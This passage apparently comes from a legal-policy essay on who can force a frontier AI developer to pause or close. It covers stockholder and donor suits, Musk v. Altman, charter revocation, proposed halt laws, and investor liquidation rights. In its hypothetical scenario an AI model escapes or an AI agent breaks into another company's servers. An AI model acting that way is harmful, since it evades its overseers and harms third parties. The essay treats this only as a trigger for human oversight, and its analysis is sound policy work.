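A hundred people who each hold 241 shares, worth about $20,000 per person at the offer price, could sue together. The number of shares they need depends on the market price on the day they file. If the price fell to half the offer price, they would need about 48,200 shares in total, or 482 each.

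Section 367 leaves the other rules for stockholder suits in place. In a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, the plaintiff must have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision. The plaintiff must also first ask the board to sue, or explain why asking would be futile. An advocacy group that wants to be able to sue must therefore buy shares before the board makes the decision it would challenge. As a stockholder, it can also ask to inspect some of the company's records, such as board minutes, if it has a proper purpose.

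A foundation could afford this. It would keep the shares as an investment, and if its lawsuit drove the price down by 10%, it would lose $200,000 on paper in addition to its legal fees. Most investors have less reason to sue, because they bought the shares to make money, and the largest shareholders could lose the most from a delay.

Suppose Tarn has listed its shares, and its board approves a release after ten minutes' discussion without asking to see the report on the escape. Stockholders with $2 million in shares could argue that the decision was uninformed. If they succeeded, the Court of Chancery might declare that the directors had breached their duty, or block the release until the board considered the evidence properly. The stockholders would probably not get damages, because Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying for mere carelessness, and section 365 generally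 treats a failure to balance as carelessness unless the director had a conflict of interest.

The board could then read the report, discuss it for a day and approve the same release. A suit over the balance can force directors to deliberate but not to put safety first, and it gives a judge no basis for ordering a wind-down.

The Tarn Council could not bring this suit, since its single Class S share falls far short of both thresholds. But it could ask a court to enforce the 180-day halt, because the certificate grants that power directly to the share and the claim does not depend on how the directors balanced their duties.

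### Musk v. Altman

Musk has pressed an outsider's claim against a frontier developer further than anyone else. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million, left its board in February 2018 and kept paying for its offices until September 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in a federal court in California. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, and that the defendants had breached it by moving OpenAI's technology and staff into a for-profit company. He also accused them of fraud and unjust enrichment. By November the complaint contained 26 claims and also named Microsoft as a defendant, for allegedly helping the others. His own AI company, xAI, and a former OpenAI board member, Shivon Zilis, joined him as plaintiffs.

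**The injunction.** Musk first tried to stop the restructuring until the court could decide the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four of his requests in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), and three of them failed at least partly because the wrong person was asking or the injury was over:

- Musk alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund competitors. The judge held that any such boycott would have hurt xAI, not Musk personally, and xAI could not produce a statement from a single investor to support the allegation.
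- He objected to the ties between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft. But the two people concerned had left their positions before the plaintiffs raised the claim.
- He and Zilis alleged self-dealing by OpenAI's directors. The California statute on self-dealing lets the attorney general sue. If the attorney general is a party, it also allows suits by the corporation, its current members, directors and officers, and relators. Musk and Zilis were at most former members, and the attorney general had not answered their request to become relators.

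The remaining request, to stop the conversion as a breach of charitable trust, came closer to succeeding. Gonzalez Rogers accepted for the purposes of the motion that a donor in Musk's position had standing. But Musk had no contract or gift document with conditions, only emails about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. There was also evidence that he had considered making it a for-profit company. She called his chance of proving that a trust existed a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. If there was a trust, she wrote, the public interest would favour protecting it, and using the public's money to fund a conversion to a for-profit would cause irreparable harm. She offered an early trial.

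Some commentators concluded that the judge doubted Musk's standing. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, published under a pseudonym, read the order more closely and argued that she doubted whether OpenAI had made an enforceable commitment at all. Her later rulings support this reading. The harm she recognised was also much narrower than many critics of OpenAI had hoped, since it concerned the misuse of charitable donations, not the danger of the technology.

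**Standing.** By May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed all three claims Musk had brought on behalf of OpenAI's nonprofit, including the one about self-dealing, because he had no standing to act for it. In January 2026 she confirmed that he could sue over his own gifts, both as the person who had created the alleged trust and because he had a special interest in its purpose. OpenAI objected that much of the money had come through donor-advised funds, which legally own a donation once the donor has handed it over. She replied that the funds had given to OpenAI on Musk's advice. She thought denying him standing would make a large number of charitable gifts harder to enforce. She left for trial the question of whether he had made his gifts conditional on OpenAI's remaining nonprofit and open-source.

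**The remedies.** Musk's standing to protect his own gifts, but not to act for the charity, led to a dispute over what he could ask for. According to OpenAI (2026), in a court filing that gives its side of the dispute, he sought more than $100 billion for himself until three weeks before the trial. He then asked instead for four things:

1. the return of all wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, to the nonprofit;
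2. the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers;
3. the undoing of the October 2025 restructuring;
4. an order holding OpenAI to its founding commitments, with the court supervising its future product releases, fundraising and corporate transactions.

The fourth would have come closest to a right to stop, because the judge could have punished OpenAI for contempt of court if a release broke the commitments. OpenAI objected that Musk was again trying to act for the nonprofit, that California law lets only a director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal, and that a court would have to police business decisions indefinitely. The last objection has some force, because OpenAI's founding commitments are so broad that the judge would have had to work out what they required of each new product. A judge who has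 the certificate from Tarn's Evaluator does not have to do this.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Gonzalez Rogers had a nine-person jury advise her but kept the final decision for herself. She repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety, and told them that a federal court might one day try a case about AI harming humanity but "that is not this trial", as Law360 reports.

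On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim and filed it in August 2024, so it was late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped his direct donations in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Altman had sent him a draft of the terms in August 2018. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he had not discovered it, until a Microsoft investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide this question before trial because it depended on disputed facts, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

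The judge was already hearing evidence on remedies, without the jury, when the verdict arrived. Musk's expert, who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, had been testifying for an hour. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the judge had always said she would accept the jury's verdict. She dismissed the claims that day.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge expected an appeal to be difficult because when the time limit expired was a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings when substantial evidence supports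 them.

**What nobody decided.** The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), which shows the verdict form. The case ended without a finding on any of these points:

- whether Musk's gifts and emails created a charitable trust;
- whether OpenAI, Altman or Brockman broke such a trust or unjustly enriched themselves;
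- whether Microsoft helped them to do so;
- whether Musk's own conduct, including his attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival, should have barred his claims;
- whether a donor could obtain the removal of directors, the reversal of the restructuring or court supervision of releases.

The judge dismissed the claim against Microsoft. The Daily Journal reports that the jury found the claim was brought too late, while Law360 reports that the jury did not need to consider it. OpenAI's April filing also listed fraud and constructive fraud among the claims for trial, but accounts of the verdict mention only charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

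Musk's wins on standing may help later donors, but they come from one federal trial judge applying California law and do not bind the state's courts. His loss is more relevant in practice, because his early knowledge of OpenAI's plans gave him evidence but also helped OpenAI show that he should have sued years earlier. Someone who receives regular reports from a developer also risks suing too late, particularly if the developer changes in steps that each seem too small to justify a lawsuit.

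### Holders with a share or a contract

A nonprofit parent avoids most of these difficulties because it can exercise its powers as a stockholder without first proving a breach. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI described the powers it planned to give its nonprofit, including sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, power to remove them at any time and for any reason, and a veto over a sale of the company. A parent like this can afford good lawyers and may know a good deal about the company, especially if the two share directors, though shared directors are also less likely to oppose decisions they helped make.

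The parent's main weakness as a holder is that its wealth is tied to the company. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion. A pause that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the nonprofit $40 billion, and a wind-down could cost it nearly the whole stake. Its directors may sincerely believe that the money will do more good than the pause. The attorney general can sue them if they neglect the charity's purpose, but will find it hard to show that a decision to protect such a large endowment was improper.

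A purpose trust with a special-class share has no such conflict if the share carries no claim on profits. The share gives the trust standing, and the trust's enforcer can take the trustees to court if they fail to act. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known trust with powers over a frontier developer. But a trust whose only asset is a share without dividends cannot pay for a lawsuit or hire its own experts. If the company pays its expenses, the trustees depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. They may also stay silent because they like the managers or doubt their own judgment on technical matters.

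Employees have the best information but usually the weakest standing to sue. An employment contract lets them sue over their pay or dismissal, but not over the safety of a model. Those who own shares face the same thresholds as other stockholders. A group of former OpenAI employees supported Musk through an amicus brief, which lets outsiders offer a court information or arguments but not demand a remedy. Many employees also want their company to carry on. Almost all of OpenAI's staff backed Altman's return in 2023. The petitioners who wrote to Bonta attributed this to the employees' financial stakes, while OpenAI said there was no evidence for that and no reason to doubt the employees' sincerity. Either motive would make the workforce an unreliable holder of a right to stop the company.

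A supplier can sue on its contract, but may not need to. If the contract lets a cloud company suspend service when an outside evaluator certifies an escape, the company can turn off the developer's access and leave the developer to sue. It would also have enough money to defend the decision. Microsoft, which agreed in 2019 to build a supercomputer for OpenAI and to be its exclusive cloud supplier, had the practical means to cut off OpenAI's access.

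But Microsoft was also an investor. According to evidence in Musk's case, Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 about plans for a new commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. The next year Microsoft invested $1 billion. Scott's email does not show that anyone acted improperly, and Microsoft had no duty to protect OpenAI's donors. Still, a supplier that shares in a developer's profits may notice a problem early and have a strong financial reason to keep quiet about it.

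Members of the public have the weakest position. They can petition an attorney general, apply to become relators or look for a statute they can sue under. The four nonprofits suing five AI developers have taken the last route, claiming that they diverted their own resources to deal with the threat. Even if a court accepts that argument, such plaintiffs will know less about the models than any other claimant.

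### Comparing the candidates

| Holder | Source of standing | Information | Money to sue | Reasons to act or stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Statute and charity law | Can demand documents, but may start with little | Public funds, with many other calls on them | Acts for the public, but may prefer to negotiate |
| Nonprofit parent | Its shares and the company's certificate | Good, especially with shared directors | Ample | A duty to its mission, but a fortune tied to the company |
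| Purpose trust | Its special-class share | Whatever the documents promise | Little, unless someone endows it | No financial stake, but perhaps too much deference to managers |
| Stockholders | Their shares, above a threshold for claims about the PBC balance | Public filings and some company records | Ample for large investors, enough for a foundation | Usually want growth, though an advocacy group may buy shares in order to sue |
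| Donors | Conditions on a gift to a charity | Poor, unless the gift includes reports | Varies | May care about the mission, or be rivals |
| Employees | Their contracts and any shares | Excellent | Little | First to see a danger, but have jobs and shares to lose |
| Suppliers | Their contracts | Good on computer use, poor on the models | Ample | Can act without a court, but lose a customer |
| General public | A few statutes, or the attorney general's permission | Poor | Little, except for large campaign groups | Bears the risk, but has no special role |

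Dissenting directors of a charity can be added to the list, though they hold their right only through an office that they may lose.

The safest choice is a holder named in the company's certificate or a contract. A named holder enforces its own right, so it does not need an exception that lets it enforce someone else's. The Tarn Council is such a holder, and because it is a nonprofit with no claim on Tarn's profits, it would lose less from a halt than OpenAI's nonprofit would. It still needs an endowment that Tarn cannot cut off, large enough to pay for experts and several years in court.

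The harder problem arises if the Council has the right to order a halt but does not use it. Since the Class S share is a charitable asset, the attorney general could sue the Council's directors for neglecting it, but the lawsuit might take longer than training the model. Naming a second holder would be quicker. The certificate could provide that if the Council has neither ordered a halt nor published its reasons for refusing within ten days of the Evaluator's certificate, a separate purpose trust may order one. The trust should have its own money and different people in charge, because a backup with the same friends and funders as the Council would probably also be reluctant to act.

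## What happens when governments try to dissolve or halt an organisation

If the Tarn Council fails to order a halt and the backup trust also fails, Delaware can still ask a court to dissolve Tarn by revoking the charter the state granted it. This power does not depend on Tarn's certificate. States have had it for well over a century, but their modern successes have mostly been against organisations that were fronts or had already stopped functioning. Newer laws and proposals would let a government halt a dangerous model without dissolving the company.

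### Taking back a charter

Section 284 of Delaware's General Corporation Law allows only the attorney general to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. If the attorney general wins, the court may appoint a receiver, who takes charge of the company's property and winds up its affairs. The court may also make any order about the assets that it considers just and equitable. A judge could therefore forbid the receiver to sell a developer's model weights, a safeguard that ordinary dissolution lacks.

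New York's attorney general can seek to dissolve a nonprofit that has exceeded its legal authority, abused its powers contrary to public policy, or done business in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner", according to New York Business Divorce's *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022). A second provision covers nonprofits whose leaders have looted the assets or kept the organisation going only for their own benefit. The state has a similar law for business corporations. In California, section 1801 of the Corporations Code allows the attorney general to seek to dissolve companies that have seriously violated the corporation statutes or fraudulently abused their powers. If the company can correct the fault, the attorney general must first give it 30 days to start doing so.

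Only the state that chartered a corporation can dissolve it this way. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Bonta cannot use section 1801 against either, whatever he proves about their conduct in California. But he can ask a judge to restrain that conduct, as he is doing in his suit against OpenAI.

Courts treat forfeiture as a last resort partly because it harms innocent people, such as customers, junior staff and small stockholders. A judge can usually stop unlawful conduct by prohibiting it or removing the people responsible. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) calls forfeiture a rare remedy for organisations whose crimes are severe and continual.

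Judges also dislike deciding for themselves what harms the public. In *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People* (1954), Delaware's attorney general asked the state's Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a segregationist nonprofit that had urged white parents to boycott a high school that was admitting eleven Black pupils. The attorney general also asked the court to bar the group, until the trial, from raising money, spending money or doing anything else in its own name. The judge observed that courts usually look for "a sustained course of fraud, immorality or violations of statutory law".

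The judge accepted that the group had exceeded its charter and had taken part in an effort to break the school-attendance laws. He let the suit continue but refused the interim order, because the boycott no longer threatened attendance and a complete halt would have taken away the group's powers "as completely as would a death sentence". If a state tried to freeze an AI developer during a forfeiture suit, the company would similarly object that it had already fixed the fault and that the order would close it before the state had proved its case. An interim order against a single model would be easier to defend.

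*Southerland v. Decimo Club* (1928), a precedent cited in the *Young* opinion, may interest critics of AI nonprofits. The Court of Chancery revoked the charter of a club that had organised as a nonprofit even though making profits was a conspicuous purpose of the club. But the court found that the club had set out to get around Delaware's corporation and tax laws. It would be hard to say the same of OpenAI, because Delaware's attorney general negotiated and allowed its present structure.

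### How five dissolution suits ended

| Organisation | What the state alleged | What it sought | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North River Sugar Refining (New York, 1890) | The company had joined a trust that controlled most American sugar refining | Loss of its charter | It lost its charter | It had given up control of its own business and helped to create a monopoly |
| Council for Tobacco Research and Tobacco Institute (New York, 1998) | The two nonprofits had misled the public about smoking | Dissolution | Both closed | The industry agreed to it in settlements |
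| Trump Foundation (New York, 2018–19) | Donald Trump had used the charity to help his campaign and his businesses | Dissolution, repayment and bans on its directors | It closed, and Trump paid $2 million | The foundation agreed to close, and a judge set the payment |
| Backpage and three related companies (Delaware, 2018–19) | They had promoted sex trafficking | Cancellation of their legal existence | They accepted cancellation | Backpage had pleaded guilty and stopped operating |
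| National Rifle Association (New York, 2020–24) | Its executives had spent its money on themselves | Dissolution, repayment and removal of the executives | The court dismissed the dissolution claims, and others succeeded | The alleged harm was mainly private, and narrower orders could deal with it |

In the 1880s the owners of most large American sugar refineries gave their shares to one board of trustees, which ran the refineries together. New York sued one of the companies in the trust, North River, and won. The state's highest court found that North River had exceeded or abused its powers in a way that threatened or harmed the public welfare. The trust's owners then moved the business into a New Jersey corporation, American Sugar Refining, in 1891 and continued to dominate the market, so buyers of sugar gained little from the ruling.

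The tobacco industry's two nonprofits were easier to close because they had no independent business. Cigarette makers paid for the Council for Tobacco Research, which funded scientists, and the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied. New York's attorney general, Dennis Vacco, sought to dissolve both in 1998. The council agreed to a plan of dissolution, and that November the national settlement between the cigarette makers and 46 states required both bodies to close. The settlement also barred the manufacturers, which continued to sell cigarettes, from re-creating the council in any form, a sensible precaution after what had happened with sugar.

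Barbara Underwood, then New York's attorney general, sued the Trump Foundation in June 2018. The foundation, which had no staff, had agreed by December to close under court supervision. In November 2019 a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million to other charities, because he had let his presidential campaign direct money that the foundation had raised for veterans. The foundation's remaining assets, about $1.8 million, also went to charities.

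Backpage ran a website notorious for prostitution advertisements. Its case was Delaware's first use of a 2018 law that extended the forfeiture power to limited liability companies, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019). By then the website had closed and Backpage had agreed to forfeit its assets to the federal government. Federal prosecutors asked Delaware to delay the cancellation until the criminal cases were over. Criminal law had already dealt with the trafficking, so the cancellation did nothing to stop it.

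The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group with several million members, was a much harder target. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, sued it and four current and former officers in August 2020, and the NRA fought the case. She alleged that its leader, Wayne LaPierre, had charged it for holiday travel, gifts and more than $1 million of private flights that he was not on, and that the leadership had retaliated against people who complained. She asked the court to dissolve the NRA and give its assets to charitable uses consistent with its mission.

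Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims in March 2022, before any trial. His opinion, published on FindLaw as *People v. National Rifle Association of America*, assumes that everything James alleged was true but finds that the harm fell mainly on the NRA, its members and its donors. James had not alleged that the misconduct benefited the NRA, that the group existed mainly to carry it out, or that it could not continue its lawful work without the accused executives. New York precedent required a "grave, substantial and continuing abuse" of a public right to justify dissolution. Cohen also thought that dissolution could burden the speech and assembly of millions of members. This concern would not have protected the NRA if the case for dissolution had been clear, but it was another reason to try all other remedies first.

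James's other claims continued and produced most of what she won. In February 2024 a jury found that the NRA had failed to administer its charitable funds properly. That July, Cohen barred LaPierre from any paid position at the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor, according to Michigan Public. In December he ordered 13 governance reforms and refused seven others, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The final judgment required the NRA to hire a court-approved compliance consultant and included a $5.4 million award against LaPierre, according to the ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*. The case took more than four years.

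The NRA also tried to escape by filing for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021, while announcing that it was in its strongest financial condition in years and was "dumping New York". A bankruptcy judge dismissed the case that May because the NRA had filed it to gain an advantage over James. An AI developer might escape more easily, since a Delaware corporation can normally become a Texas or Nevada corporation if its board and stockholders approve.

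A frontier developer would be in a weaker position than the NRA in one respect, because an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers harms the public more directly than LaPierre's flights did. In its commentary on the ruling, *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General's Bid* (2022), the law firm Crowell & Moring identified consumer fraud as a public harm that may justify dissolution. A developer that persistently lied about the safety of its products might fit that description. But a developer also has a large lawful business, and any judge would ask why a prohibition, a fine or new managers would not be enough. The state would probably need to show that the company had defied narrower orders or that nobody could run it lawfully. Gathering that evidence could take years, so forfeiture is best seen as a last resort against a developer that refuses to obey the courts.

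### Sweet Briar College

Sometimes outsiders go to court to keep an institution open. In March 2015 the board of Sweet Briar, a women's college in Virginia, announced that it would close the college that summer because of financial problems it considered insurmountable, although the college still had an endowment of roughly $85 million. Ellen Bowyer, the attorney for the surrounding county, sued on the state's behalf. She argued that the will of the college's founder, Indiana Fletcher Williams, had placed its property in a charitable trust, and that the directors could not simply abandon the trust's purpose.

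The trial judge temporarily stopped Sweet Briar College from spending donations on the closure, but thought that trust law could not apply to a corporation. In June the Virginia Supreme Court held that it could, and sent the case back to him without deciding whether the college was a trust. The prospect of a ruling on that question led the parties to settle within two weeks. An alumnae group promised $12 million, the state's attorney general agreed to release $16 million of the endowment from restrictions, and the president and a majority of the board stepped down. The college opened that autumn and is still operating.

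Bowyer's suit matters to anyone who, like Dickens, wants an AI developer to close voluntarily. If a nonprofit's directors voted for safety reasons to close a developer that the nonprofit controlled, donors or officials could argue that the directors were abandoning the charity's purpose, and a judge might pause the closure during the litigation. The directors would have a stronger defence if the charity's founding documents already stated that closing the developer could serve that purpose. A for-profit developer without a charitable parent would mostly avoid this problem, though its stockholders would still have to approve the closure.

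### Laws that could halt a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

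The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of them yet. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's main duties. The larger gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release on the market. If Tarn trained a dangerous model in California and used it only to help design the next one, the Commission would probably have no power over it.

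American states have concentrated on disclosure. The laws of California, New York and Illinois all centre on safety frameworks that developers must publish and follow, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

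None of the three laws lets an official order a pause or a recall. New York's legislature came close in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition.

SB 53 does make it easier to enforce the commitments in a large developer's published framework. Breaking them carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. If Tarn's framework said it would pause at a certain level of danger, and Tarn carried on, California could fine it. But Tarn could pay the fine and continue training, or revise the framework beforehand and publish its reasons. A state that wants to force a halt still has to rely on general laws, as Bonta is doing.

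Federal proposals differ on whether anyone should be able to block a model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The proposal would also override state laws on the same risks.

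OpenAI says in the same document that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation. Yet its proposal lets each company decide whether to release its own models. In terms of Tarn's four clauses, the government would have a notice right. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that even this right would depend on CAISI having enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

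The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would go much further. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, describes the bill's section 8 as the first provision in an introduced federal bill that would let someone turn a frontier model off. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The company would get a quick hearing, at which the government would have to prove its case.

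Each day of disobedience would count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $10 million. A company that defied a provisional order and then a final one could owe:

(45 + 90) days × $10 million = $1.35 billion

Anthropic raised sixty times that amount when it went public, so a rich developer might regard the fine as affordable. The bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations would probably deter the developer's executives more than the fine would.

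The Canary commentary also finds serious weaknesses in the bill, which provides no money and no power to demand documents. Only the outside verifiers of about five very large companies would have to warn the Secretary of a danger, and the Secretary would not have to act on the warning. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January.

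In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published its own design. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would let senior federal officials halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall a model already in service. The order would take effect at once but expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court decided, up to a fixed limit, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This sequence works better for AI than a charter suit does, because the model is off while the judge examines the evidence.

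ARI would also require each developer to write the conditions for stopping into its own safety framework, which the government would hold to a minimum standard. If the two disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would stop until they settled the dispute. This would probably affect more models than the emergency power, since disputes about safeguards are far more common than imminent disasters.

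Amodei's outline of November 2026 would give the government the broadest authority of the American proposals. In the passages Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes letting the government block commercial releases, internal use and training that present an unacceptable risk to the public. He would also forbid companies to use a significantly stronger model to improve later models for an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. Lifland's modelling suggests that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both estimates are highly uncertain.

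Unlike OpenAI, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. The charity and charter powers described above come only from state law, so a broad federal override could weaken the few tools outsiders have.

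| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who could order a halt? | What could it cover? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission | A model's availability in the EU | Leaves out most purely internal research |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | California's in force, the others from January 2027 | Nobody | Nothing | Fines and disclosure only |
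| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | Nobody | Nothing | Release can follow a missed deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use and release | 45 days, then 90, unless renewed |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | Named senior officials | Development, internal use and release, including recall | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Federal government | Training, internal use and release | Congress would have to define the process |

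### The risk of political misuse

An official who can halt an AI developer can use that power to punish a critic or help a competitor. The official might also hint at a halt to get a favour, which would be much harder to detect because there would be no order for a court to review.

The NRA made this objection to James's suit, calling it a political vendetta. It had some grounds for suspicion. James had promised to "take on" Trump when she ran for office in 2018, according to MPR News' *N.Y.'s crusading attorney general wins again with NRA verdict, Trump judgment* (2024), and in the same campaign she called the NRA a terrorist organisation. But the courts handled the case fairly well. Cohen dismissed James's bid to dissolve the NRA but let her claims about its money proceed, and she largely proved them. In December 2023 an appeals court rejected the NRA's argument that she had sued in retaliation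 for its speech. The New York Appellate Digest explains that such a claim fails if the official had probable cause to investigate and sue, as James did.

An official's hostility therefore does not protect an organisation that has probably broken the law, but it cannot justify an excessive remedy either. This balance is reasonable for a charity suit. It would be less reassuring to an AI developer under an emergency order, because the NRA kept working during the 19 months it waited for Cohen's ruling. A developer that had to stop training for that long before a judge considered its objections might never catch up with its competitors.

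The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is more worrying. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

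The designation does not stop Anthropic from training or releasing models. The two courts applied different laws, so their decisions do not directly contradict each other. But a company that believes an official is punishing it cannot count on the courts to agree with it, particularly if the official cites national security. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. By that reasoning, a military customer might also object to a body like the Tarn Council, which could switch off a model the customer depends on. If a drafter expects the developer to have military customers, the drafter should decide in advance whether a halt applies to them.

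Officials are already using informal powers, so refusing to give the government a formal one would not remove the danger. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. LawAI, a legal research group, says the government is relying on potentially questionable legal authorities, with no due process for the company, and wants Congress to correct this as soon as possible. Amodei also wants a defined procedure that would avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

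ARI's short deadline is the best of the proposed safeguards, because it forces the government to explain itself to a judge within days. The FRONTIER Act's written finding would also help by giving the judge something definite to test. The bill would also make section 8 the only route by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. This would prevent the kind of informal blocking that ARI describes, but a Secretary of Commerce who was friendly with a developer could then protect it from any such federal restriction by doing nothing.

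Political favouritism of this kind is a good reason to have private rights as well as public ones. The Tarn Council's power to order a 180-day halt does not depend on who wins an election, and Tarn would find it hard to portray a halt as a vendetta because it agreed to the terms in its own certificate.

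## What happens when investors force a liquidation or take their money out

Investors have long used private rights to close companies or withdraw their money. These rights work well against funds that hold shares or cash, but they have often led to long lawsuits, partial payments or a sale to a buyer who keeps the business running when used against operating businesses. Investors' rights to take back or withhold money put pressure on OpenAI to become more commercial.

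### The tools investors can use

The most direct tool is a vote to dissolve the company. In Delaware, the board must first adopt a resolution to dissolve, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must then approve it. Stockholders can bypass the board only by unanimous written consent, which is practically impossible to get at a listed company. In a California corporation, holders of half the voting power can choose to wind up the company without the board's approval.

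If the directors are too divided to make decisions and the stockholders cannot break the tie, a stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, who takes over the company's management. A custodian must normally keep the business running and may liquidate it only with the court's permission. A custodian could therefore defeat a right to stop that relies on deadlocking the board. Suppose the Council had elected three of Tarn's six directors, and those three blocked every budget to prevent further training. Another stockholder could ask for a custodian, arguing that the deadlock threatened Tarn with irreparable injury, and the custodian might approve the budget. The Council's express power to order a halt is safer because it does not depend on paralysing the board.

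A stockholder who opposes a merger and thinks the price is too low can seek appraisal. A court determines the fair value of the shares, and the company pays it in cash. The stockholder may get a better price, but the merger still goes ahead. Delaware denies this right to many holders of listed shares, particularly when they receive other listed shares in exchange. Until 2020, Delaware also offered appraisal to stockholders who objected when their company became a public benefit corporation (PBC).

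A redemption right requires a company to buy back an investor's shares at a set price after a set date. Venture capital investors often want one attached to their preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock when the company pays its owners. A fixed-life vehicle, such as a typical private equity fund, ends on a date set in its founding documents unless the investors agree to extend it.

An investor with none of these rights can still run an activist campaign, which means buying a stake and persuading other shareholders to elect new directors or vote for a liquidation. Such a campaign would have almost no chance of succeeding at Anthropic, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control the important votes.

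### Closed-end funds

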